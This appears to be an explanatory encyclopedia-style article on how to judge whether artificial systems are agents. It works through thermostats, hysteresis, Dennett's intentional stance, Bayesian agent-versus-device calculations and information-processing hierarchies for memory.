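# Criteria for Agency and Self-Modelling in Artificial Systems

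## Agents, feedback controllers and the thermostat that remembers

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People and animals are the standard cases, but researchers disagree about whether bacteria, robots, neural networks and household thermostats also qualify. The disagreement has become practical because engineers now build networks that keep a record of past events, carry some representation of themselves and recover from disturbances, all features that many people associate with agents.

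*From Prediction to Self* (2026) traces how a small recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its activity back into itself at each step, comes to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Four conditions were together sufficient: a persistent internal state, actions that changed what the network sensed next, feedback about its own body, and capacities that became active at different times. The paper describes this staggered activation as the most robust route, though not the only one. It measures agency by how much knowing one's own action improves prediction. In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (2026), a simulated agent made of spiking neurons (artificial neurons that signal in brief pulses) learned to avoid an action that was immediately comfortable but later harmful. The experimenters then erased its memory of individual episodes and let its neural activity die away. The avoidance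 persisted in the learned connection strengths, and the paper calls the result a "durable behavioral self".

A thermostat also has a persistent state and acts in a loop with its surroundings. So what would show that a neural network, or a network joined to a memory store, is an agent and not just a feedback mechanism? Answering this requires a few terms from control engineering and an exact account of what a very simple controller can do.

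### Basic terms of control and memory

Åström and Murray's 2008 control engineering textbook defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. For example, a heater warms a room, and the room's temperature determines whether the heater runs. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. The centrifugal governor on early steam engines worked this way. As the engine sped up, two spinning balls swung outward and a linkage closed the throttle.

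The state of a system is what it carries forward in time that affects how it responds to later inputs. For Åström and Murray, it is the set of variables that summarise the past well enough to predict the future. An astronomer who knows the present positions and velocities of the planets can forecast their motion without knowing where they were last year. The usual mathematical form has two parts,

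dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = h(x, u),

where x is the state, u the input and y the output that an observer can measure. The first equation gives the rate at which the state changes, and the second gives what shows on the outside.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A thermostat's policy fits in a sentence, while a large neural network's is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts. A frozen network, whose weights no longer change while people use it, can still have a state, because its internal activity may carry over from one step to the next or because it may write to a store and read from it later. The spiking experiment relied on the difference between weights and state. After the experimenters emptied the store, the learned weights kept the avoidance going.

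Finally, an attractor is a set of states toward which a system moves from many starting points and to which it returns after a small push. The lowest point of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, as it is for the thermostat.

### A thermostat with two thresholds

The simplest on-off controller has a single switching point. If a thermostat turned the heater on below 20 °C and off above it, even tiny fluctuations around 20 °C would make the heater switch rapidly on and off. Designers avoid this by setting two separate switching points. Dennis Bernstein describes a thermostat that turns the furnace on at 68 °F and off at 72 °F in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007).

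A similar device with rounder numbers could turn the heater on when the room falls below 19 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. Between those temperatures, it would leave the heater as it was. If the room warms by 0.1 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.05 °C a minute with it off, warming from 19 to 21 °C takes 20 minutes, cooling back takes 40, and the whole cycle lasts an hour.

The room passes through 20 °C twice in each cycle, once while warming with the heater on and once while cooling with the heater off. Predicting what happens next therefore requires the switch position as well as the temperature. The room will reach 21 °C in 10 minutes if the heater is on, or 19 °C in 20 minutes if it is off. The switch position is one bit of memory, and it is a state in the textbook sense because it summarises the past in a way that improves prediction. The device has no other memory,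 so it keeps no record of whether the last cold spell came an hour ago or a year ago.

Engineers use the term hysteresis for this dependence on the path of the input, and a thermostat of this kind is a hysteresis controller. Bernstein traces hysteresis to what he calls multistability, the existence of two or more attracting equilibria for the same constant input. If someone held the air around the device at exactly 20 °C, the switch would stay in whichever position it was already in, on or off.

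Suppose someone opens a window and the room drops to 16 °C. The heater comes on, and once the window is shut the room warms at its usual rate. It re-enters the normal range after 30 minutes and reaches 21 °C after 50, when the ordinary cycle resumes. The cycle is an attractor of the room and thermostat together. The only lasting trace of the disturbance is in the timing. If the cold air came in quickly, just as the heater had switched off at 21 °C, the next switch-off comes after 50 minutes instead of 60, and every later cycle runs ten minutes early.

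The device thus has memory and recovers from a perturbation, with no learning and no model of the room. Much more elaborate systems also show hysteresis. *CrystalMem* (2026) reports it in the memory stores of software agents built on language models. Its experiments cut each store to a quarter of its capacity and then restored the full capacity. With four existing methods of managing the store, performance levelled off at between 71% and 89% of its earlier value, because deleted entries stayed deleted. With the paper's own method, it returned to 98.4%. The path dependence harms these agents, whereas the thermostat is deliberately designed to have it in order to protect the heater. By itself, it is weak evidence about agency in either case.

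### Purpose as negative feedback

The idea that such a device might have a purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Norbert Wiener's wartime work with Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

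In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by successive divisions, looking only at what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it, not at its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the output energy, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback from the goal along the way. A frog striking at a fly moves too fast for any correction, while a target-seeking torpedo corrects itself continuously. Behaviour that uses feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be.

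Rosenblueth and colleagues did not hold that every machine has a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without one. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not toward any final condition. A gun can serve its owner's purposes, but it doesn't need a goal to work, since anyone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo differs because its remaining error controls its movement. They therefore used "teleology", the old philosophical word for explanation by ends, to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This removed the long-standing objection that a future end cannot cause a present movement, since the cause is now the present distance from the target.

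They conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, and the concession matters. Their essay never mentions a thermostat, but the two-threshold device, taken together with its heater, meets their description. It supplies its own output energy, it brings the room to a definite condition, and the temperature corrects it on the way. It belongs beside the amoeba, in the class of purposeful, feedback-driven, non-predictive behaviour. Nor does the next division up keep ordinary controllers out. Many industrial controllers add a term that extends the current trend of the error a short way into the future,

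e(t + T) ≈ e(t) + T · de/dt,

where e is the error and T the time looked ahead. Åström and Murray note that a good household thermostat anticipates in a similar way, turning the heater off before the room reaches its target. That is a simple form of prediction, and hardly anyone would take it to turn a heating control into an agent.

Some writers accept the consequence. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, counts a thermostat as an agent with preferences that its designer has embedded in it, though it arguably does not know them. It also counts teams of robots and society as a whole as agents. This broad usage suits a textbook on how to design such systems, but it means that the word "agent" no longer distinguishes a language model with a memory store from a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities,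 each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up scores low, but high enough that they see little reason to deny it some claim to agency. Tests are still needed to establish which capacities a given network has.

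### Four conditions for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. Their paper *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives a shorter list, with four conditions, and uses a thermostat to illustrate them.

| Condition | What it requires | The two-threshold thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Something separates the system from its surroundings | The casing, or the casing and the heater together |
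| Source of action | The system originates its own actions | An internal switch turns the heater on, though always in response to the room |
| Goal | A goal or norm regulates its dealings with the environment | A range of 19 to 21 °C, which the designer or the household chose |
| Adaptive pursuit | The system uses its inputs to steer toward the goal | The heater responds to temperature, but the rule never changes |

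The second condition separates a bird flapping its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The third is the easiest to satisfy in theory. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of 20 °C. They conclude that all four conditions depend on choices an observer makes, which many researchers dispute. The list is a useful starting point whether or not they are right.

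They took it largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which has three conditions, includes adaptive pursuit in the condition on norms, and makes the conditions much harder to meet. *Defining Agency* requires an agent to define its own boundary, actively modulate its exchange with the environment, and do so according to norms that arise from within, which it traces to the system's need to keep itself going. Its test cases show what each condition contributes. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body but don't follow any norm. A kitten being warmed by its mother has its needs met, but through the mother's activity rather than its own. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions.

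Barandiaran and colleagues also note that a norm is something a system can fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, so it is not a norm for them. A room at 16 °C is a failure of some kind, so the thermostat comes closer to having a norm than a rock does. But it is a failure by the household's standard, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold. On the strict version of the list, the thermostat therefore fails the condition on norms, and probably the one on boundaries too, since a manufacturer decided where the device ends. Current AI agents are in a similar position because, as Chai and Railton observe, their goals mostly come from the people who operate them.

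Adaptive pursuit raises a different difficulty. The thermostat's output changes with its input, but the rule that connects them stays the same. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to make this distinction exact. Their first class of systems has no memory. Their second has an internal state but a fixed rule. In the third, the system's own output alters the rule:

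rule(t+1) = G(rule(t), output(t)),

where G is some procedure for updating. They hold that agency requires the third class, though membership does not guarantee it. They put classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch between full power and none, in the second. With its stored bit, the two-threshold device plainly belongs with the latter.

The equation alone does not keep the thermostat in the second class. The device can also be described as having one threshold at a time, 21 °C while the heater is on and 19 °C while it is off. Each output then sets the threshold that governs the next one, as the equation requires, so the thermostat becomes a third-class system without any change to its wiring. Kagan and colleagues answer a similar worry about an electronic component by saying that a rule counts as fixed if its form and parameters stay constant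 while only the state varies. That is reasonable, but it depends on first deciding what is a parameter and what is a state. By the same standard, a recurrent network whose parameters, the weights, are frozen also falls into the second class, even though the paper lists recurrent networks in general under the third.

### Definition, evidence and consciousness

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish what agency is, what would be evidence of it, and whether a system is conscious. The four conditions are a proposed definition of agency. People can agree on them and still disagree about whether a particular network meets them, because no instrument measures a boundary or a goal the way a thermometer measures temperature.

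Kagan and colleagues explain why behaviour can mislead in both directions as evidence of agency. A capacity can be present without showing, as when a strong poker player loses because of bad cards. Systems that behave the same way can also differ widely inside. The second problem is more serious for claims about memory and recovery. If an agent and a plain controller would each return a room to 21 °C after a window is opened in 95 cases out of 100, seeing the room recover does not change the odds between them. An observation supports agency only to the extent that it is more likely from an agent than from the best null model, meaning the simplest non-agent mechanism that might produce the same result.

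The two-threshold thermostat is a sufficient null model for memory and recovery alone. It learns nothing, so it is not sufficient for the spiking agent that kept avoiding harm after the experimenters erased its stored episodes. A fair comparison for that agent would be a controller that adjusts one of its thresholds after bad outcomes and stores the new value permanently, because it would also keep behaving differently after someone wiped its event log.

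Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Barandiaran and colleagues chose "agency" as their starting point partly to avoid disputes over terms such as "conscious being" and "mind". Human cases suggest that controlled responses can occur without awareness. In blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual cortex respond to things in front of them while reporting no awareness of seeing them. Kagan and colleagues suggest that these responses, though more complex than reflexes, may not be the actions of an agent, and note that the patients report no sense of agency over them. Blindsight therefore shows that a visually guided response alone is poor evidence of awareness, but it is not a clear example of agency without consciousness.

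## Is agency in the system or in the description of it?

Whether a thermostat meets the four conditions for agency depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire around such choices in *True Believers* (1981). He asked what an observer gains by describing something as an agent, and whether that gain reflects a fact about the thing or only about the observer.

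### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. Anyone who can read the dial of an alarm clock can predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People play against chess computers this way. A typical position allows many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen good ones, so assuming that the computer wants to win rules out most of them.

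For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and nothing more is needed. He excludes the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. Someone could credit it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there, and it does remain there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and could pick beliefs and desires to match, so attributing them added no predictive power.

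The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for an intentional system than the lectern. Someone who knows nothing about its wiring can predict that it will turn the boiler off once it "believes" the room is warm enough, though an engineer can predict this without referring to belief. Dennett calls it about the most degenerate case of an intentional system that could hold anyone's attention. Its supposed belief is hardly about heat, since the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

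He then imagines improving the device by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until it is fit for almost nothing except heating rooms. Dennett thinks that by then it has beliefs about heat. Its connections to the world grow in number throughout the transition, and he finds "no magic moment" in it.

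Robert Nozick objected that Daniel Dennett's intentional-stance account makes belief depend on the observer's limitations. Martians with a complete command of physics could predict every human movement, just as an engineer predicts a thermostat, and from their point of view people would have no beliefs. Dennett replies that a stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market would respond the same way. A Martian who predicted only the actual movements would not know that the others would have had the same effect. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success or failure is then "perfectly objective".

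In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows the data to be described in fewer bits than listing them one by one, whether or not anyone has found that description. A picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Two people can also find different real patterns in the same picture, because they can make different trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails and Brown uses a complicated one that seldom does. Both get rich betting on the next dot if they allow for their own error rates, though many other patterns would have bankrupted them.

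The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, also uses patterns to justify explanations in terms of wants and thoughts. Such an explanation groups together all the different things an animal does because it wants food and thinks they will provide it, and a chemical explanation would miss that grouping. Bennett contrasts this with the view that observers need no justification for the concepts they apply, which easily allows wants and thoughts to be attributed to thermostats and "makes some people's blood boil". Thermostats do badly by Bennett's standard, because one mechanical rule already covers every occasion on which a thermostat switches, and attributing a desire for warmth to it would group nothing more together.

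### Devices and agents as competing descriptions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It sets the design stance aside and compares two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a desire to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. Although it can play at a high level just by reacting, without searching ahead, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The paper places the thermostat, which Dennett in later work called the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, "on the knife edge", because "if it is too cold,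 start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

The observer begins with a collection of possible devices and a collection of possible goals, and gives each a prior weight. Md is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over the devices. Mg is the corresponding average over the goals. If the observer initially thinks agent and device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

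P(agent) = Mg / (Md + Mg).

The agents may make mistakes. Each takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Devices may also depart from their rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device description assigns an action to each combination of the triangle's last action and the kind of cell directly ahead. With four actions and six kinds of cell, there are 24 combinations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. Because the rules include the last action, behaviour that uses one bit of memory, like the two-threshold thermostat's, already counts as device behaviour. An agent description specifies one of the balloons as the goal and the best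 routes to it. The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path, so the calculation compares descriptions of a path and does not depend on whether the triangle has a goal of its own.

The values in the table are the negative natural logarithms of the two averages. Lower is better, and a difference of d multiplies the odds by eᵈ.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better description |
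|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to the green one, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
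| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The direct route to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The roundabout route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach and few simple rules would lead to it. A rule for turning when a wall is ahead describes the wall-follower more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

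Random movement shows a limit of the method. Guessing each of the four actions with equal probability would give a loss of 138.63, lower than that of either description, so neither captures a pattern. The calculation has no third category for this case, so the 0.92 for "device" means only that the goal-based description fit slightly worse.

Goals do well on the direct routes because they determine what to do even in places the triangle has not yet visited. A device average has to learn each new combination separately, and at the first encounter it assigns every action a probability of one in four. Letting devices sense the triangle's exact position would not help, because every cell on a direct route is new and they would do no better than guessing. This comparison is a numerical example of Bennett's point about grouping.

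### Ten choices by a thermostat

An observer can apply the same formulas by hand to a thermostat with a single threshold at 20 °C. Suppose the observer takes ten room temperature readings, five below 20 °C and five above. The heater is on at every cold reading and off at every warm one.

Take the agent description first, with the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C. When there are two possible actions and one is better each time, the likelihood of T choices, of which k serve the goal, is

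1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of T. All ten choices serve the goal, so the likelihood is 1/11.

For the device description, a context in which one action occurs a times and the other b times contributes

a! b! / (a + b + 1)!.

The cold and warm contexts each occur five times, and each always gets the same response. Each therefore contributes a factor of 5!/6! = 1/6, so the device likelihood is 1/36. P(agent) is then (1/11)/(1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 0.77.

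That would make the thermostat probably an agent, but the calculation assumes that the observer already knows the right goal. Suppose instead that the observer considers four possible goals: keep the room near 20 °C, make it as hot as possible, burn as little fuel as possible, or heat only at night. If the heater's choices fit each of the last three only half the time, each of those three goals has a likelihood of 1/11 × 1/252 = 1/2772. With equal weights on the four goals, Mg is ¼ × (1/11 + 3/2772), or about 0.023, against 0.028 for the device, and P(agent) falls from 0.77 to about 0.45. P(agent) also depends on the prior odds. If the observer knew the goal but thought that only one system in ten was an agent, it would be 0.27 instead of 0.77.

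More data reduces the effect of the list of goals. After 100 readings of the same kind, P(agent) with four candidate goals rises to about 0.87, although the thermostat has not become more of an agent. The probability rises because the device description has two response rates to estimate, one for cold rooms and one for warm ones, while the goal has a single error rate. If the observer instead considers the four fixed rules for two contexts and gives each rule a single error rate, P(agent) stays at about one third however many readings come in, because one of the rules predicts exactly the same behaviour as the goal.

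Orseau and colleagues also considered an idealised observer who includes every device that a computer program could describe, weighting each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Because some of these programs plan toward goals, any agent can be redescribed as a device with a fixed number of extra bits, however long its behaviour goes on. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but the penalty doesn't count the computation that agent descriptions use for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by reducing the weight of each goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. Even the ideal observer has to decide how to weight goals against mechanisms, so they call their result a subjective probability.

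### Every behaviour is best for some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which behaviours an observer can describe as the pursuit of a goal at all. They represent a system only by its outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after every possible history. The observer invents an environment with a condition for success. A behaviour is optimal for that environment if no other gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The invented environment represents the beliefs and goals the observer attributes to the system, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

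Every system is optimal for some environment of this kind. For instance, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good. A stricter test requires an environment in which the observed behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that the behaviours that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which involve no chance. For any such behaviour, an observer can invent an environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. The thermostat passes because it can be described as "believing" that a single wrong switch would make success impossible, and Dennett's lectern passes too. A system that acts partly at random fails because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

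*Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), contains the proofs and also gives an exception for systems with limited memory. The exception is based on a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to take the second of two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off and misses his exit if he never does, so his only chance of taking the right one is to choose at random each time.

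The theorems show that the silly attributions cannot be excluded by requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence arrives. If a behaviour is optimal for an environment, then after each step its continuation is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule with the added assumption that success has not yet occurred. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and entering a state where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters a state where action B would bring its first, and it cannot tell the two states apart. It should choose B, since A could help only if it had already succeeded. The result holds for any optimal behaviour without such limits on memory, including that of the thermostat described as fearing a single wrong switch.

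McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge to attempts, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, to recognise agents from behaviour. The result does show that the existence of a suitable goal is not by itself evidence of agency. But Orseau and colleagues also weight goals by a prior that favours short descriptions. The goal "do exactly what this system does" takes about as long to state as the behaviour itself, so it gets very little weight. Their method therefore depends largely on the prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to tell which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer depends on the limited resources of real agents.

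*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that several interpretations of a system's behaviour can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so proposed measurements of goal-directedness cannot be said to track goals. If a system eats a piece of cheese, an observer may be unable to tell whether it was hungry or wanted to keep the cheese from others. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), this problem is worse for language models than for animals. People can reasonably assume that a dog wants food and infer from its actions where it believes the food is. With a language model, they are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

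### The argument from reference frames

Abel and colleagues argue that all four conditions for agency, not just goals, depend on the observer in this way. They call the necessary choices a reference frame. Their argument has a premise for each choice: the system's boundary, the variables used to decide what causes its actions, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and the kinds of change that count as adaptation.

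One premise is that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who ends at the hand for some activities and at the tip of the stick for others. In a learning system built on a neural network, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. That choice can change important quantities, including the system's best policy.

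The source of an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Abel and colleagues base this on earlier work that identifies agents in such models, and they hold that in some cases an observer can identify an agent using one plausible set of variables but not another.

For goals, they point to inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from behaviour what reward a system is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, to distinguish meaningful goals from empty ones. The theorems of McGregor and colleagues strengthen this premise considerably.

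Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A system that follows a fixed rule, such as a thermostat, is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that every verdict about agency is relative to a frame, because agency consists of the last three conditions holding together for a chosen boundary. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their conclusion covers every system, but their premises concern only "nearly all" systems, "many" systems, or the existence of some cases. A condition can also vary between frames without changing the verdict. In some frames a stone has the goal of rolling downhill, but if it originates none of its actions in any plausible frame, it is not an agent in any of them. The argument therefore shows that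 a verdict requires choices, but not that different choices would change every verdict.

### Whether a frame makes the answer arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object that the view "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a related problem about boundaries. If an outside agent has to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, another agent has to draw the boundary around that agent, and so on without end.

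Kagan and colleagues identify an unwelcome consequence but do not say which premise is false. Their own classification also depends on a choice between parameters and states. The regress is a serious problem if an observer's boundary creates the agent, but less serious if the boundary only specifies what someone is measuring. In Orseau and colleagues' method, the observer is a calculation, and one can run it without first deciding whether it is an agent.

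Speed in physics is a partial parallel to agency. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 moves at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and adding the train's speed converts the first into the second. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a conversion rule for agency. Still, two observers who arrive at 0.77 and 0.45 for the same thermostat can trace their disagreement to the list of goals, and each can reproduce the other's number.

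*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) likewise measures agency relative to what the observer counts as outside the system, which features count as objects, and how far ahead the observer looks. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because these choices specify what is being studied, and it compares systems only when the choices match. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might determine which frame to use. That would bring back Dennett's standard. It would also remove much of the arbitrariness their premises depend on, because some frames predict better than others.

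How much the observer's choices affect the verdict varies greatly from case to case. For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, an observer who kept the same devices and goals would prefer the device description only if they thought agents were rarer than about one in 940. The verdict on the thermostat flips when the observer adds three more goals. Even a verdict with a large margin can be unstable. On the path that changed direction halfway, the agent description wins by 34 units if agents may change goals and loses by 28 if they may not. Because a goal chosen afterwards can always be made to fit, anyone who claims that a neural network pursues a goal has to choose the candidate goals and the competing simple controllers before looking at its behaviour. They then have to check whether the verdict holds when those choices vary.

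## Memory and hysteresis

Memory is easier to test for than a goal. An experimenter can present the same input after two different pasts and see whether the response differs. The two-threshold thermostat passes this test with a single bit of memory, so a positive result means little unless the experimenter knows what kind of memory produced it. A lag is a trace of the past that vanishes when the input changes slowly enough. Hysteresis in the strict sense remains however slowly the input changes, and a system that has it can hold its state indefinitely. Predictive memory distinguishes pasts that lead to different futures, whatever mechanism stores them. Researchers have cited all three kinds of memory in arguments about agency, often without separating them.

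### Telling a lag from hysteresis

Suppose a thermostat has only one threshold, at 20 °C, but a sluggish thermometer. Its reading is a leaky average, which moves toward the true temperature at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

dy/dt = (u − y)/τ,

where u is the true temperature, y the reading and τ a time constant, here 10 minutes. When the air warms steadily at 0.1 °C a minute, the reading trails by τ times that rate, or 1 °C. An experimenter who disconnects the heater and warms and cools the air at this speed will see the thermostat switch off at a true 21 °C on the way up and on at a true 19 °C on the way down. The two-threshold thermostat does exactly the same.

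At a tenth of the speed, the reading trails by only 0.1 °C. The sluggish device now switches at 20.1 and 19.9 °C, while the two-threshold device still switches at 21 and 19. Bernstein proposes this test in IEEE Control Systems Magazine. Plotting a system's output against an input that cycles up and down usually gives a loop. In a stable linear system, such as a leaky average or a weight on a spring with a damper, the loop narrows to a line as the cycle slows. A book pushed back and forth across a desk still gives a loop, because friction takes energy from each cycle however slowly the book moves. Bernstein reserves the word "hysteresis" for loops that remain in the slow limit. Others use it more broadly. *Dynamic hysteresis and transitions controlled by asymmetry in potential* (2025), a physics paper, uses "dynamic hysteresis" for loops that tend to vanish under slow driving and "static hysteresis"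 for those that remain.

A second test is to hold the input constant by bringing the air to 20.5 °C and keeping it there. The sluggish thermometer settles at 20.5 °C whether the air was previously colder or warmer, and the heater ends up off. The two-threshold thermostat stays in whichever position it was in when the air reached 20.5 °C, even after a year.

In *What is Hysteresis?*, Morris builds both observations into a definition. A hysteretic system has several stable resting states and settles into one of them much faster than its input changes. The Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch with two thresholds, settles in about 40 microseconds in a typical circuit, so an observer sees only its two resting outputs. Bacteria can carry a similar switch made of two genes that repress each other. When experimenters slowly add a chemical, the level of one protein jumps at a critical concentration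 and stays high after they remove the chemical.

Neither test is perfect. An integrator, which adds up its input, keeps its total forever once the input stops, yet Morris does not count it as hysteretic because it is linear. Magnetised iron is a standard example of hysteresis, but heat can slowly change its magnetisation even in a constant field, so the result of a holding test depends on how long the experimenter waits. Lag and hysteresis can also occur together. In Morris's simulations of a flexible beam in a magnetic field, the loops are indistinguishable at three very low speeds but change shape at higher speeds. A loop recorded at one speed could therefore come from lag, hysteresis or both.

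### Three classes of information processing

Loops of this kind are the main evidence for memory in the hierarchy that Kagan and colleagues propose as a necessary condition for agency. The hierarchy sorts systems by how they turn an input I into an output R, with ε standing for random noise. Kagan and colleagues simulate a device for each class and drive all three with a smoothly oscillating input.

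| Class | Equation | Simulated device | Output plotted against input |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: memoryless | R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t) | A "thermostatic switch" | Two fixed levels of gain, no loop |
| II: fixed rule with a state | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A memristor | A loop that retraces itself |
| III: rule that changes with past output | R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)) | An adaptive memristor | A loop that drifts |

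In Class I, α is a gain that may change over time but never in response to the input. Anyone who knows α can therefore recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. In Class II, the rule T may reshape the input irreversibly, for example by filtering it or comparing it with a threshold.

The equations help to explain why on/off thermostats appear under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, usually another name for the same thing, under Class II. A single-threshold thermostat fits Class I because it has no memory, but it also fits Class II because its output is irreversible, being "on" at both 12 °C and 18 °C. The equation for Class II contains no explicit state, so a memoryless threshold satisfies it. The scheme treats irreversibility and memory as one step up the hierarchy, but the simplest thermostat has only irreversibility.

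The simulated thermostat does not settle the matter, because it isn't a thermostat in the usual sense. Its gain is

α(t) = α_off·[1 − s(t)] + α_on·s(t),

where s(t) is a square wave that switches between 0 and 1 on a fixed schedule. Kagan and colleagues specify that s does not depend on the input. The device resembles a heater on a timer, with no measurement of temperature and no feedback. An actual two-threshold thermostat under the same oscillating drive would trace a loop, and by the paper's own criterion it would have memory.

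A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already carried. In the simulation, a state η shifts the resistance between a high and a low limit, and it changes according to

dη/dt = k·i(t) − a·η,

where i is the current, and k and a are constants. The state is a leaky total of past current. If someone removes the voltage, the current stops and η decays to zero, so the device gradually forgets. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that a loop does not measure how much a system remembers or for how long. They do not slow the drive to find out whether the loop would survive.

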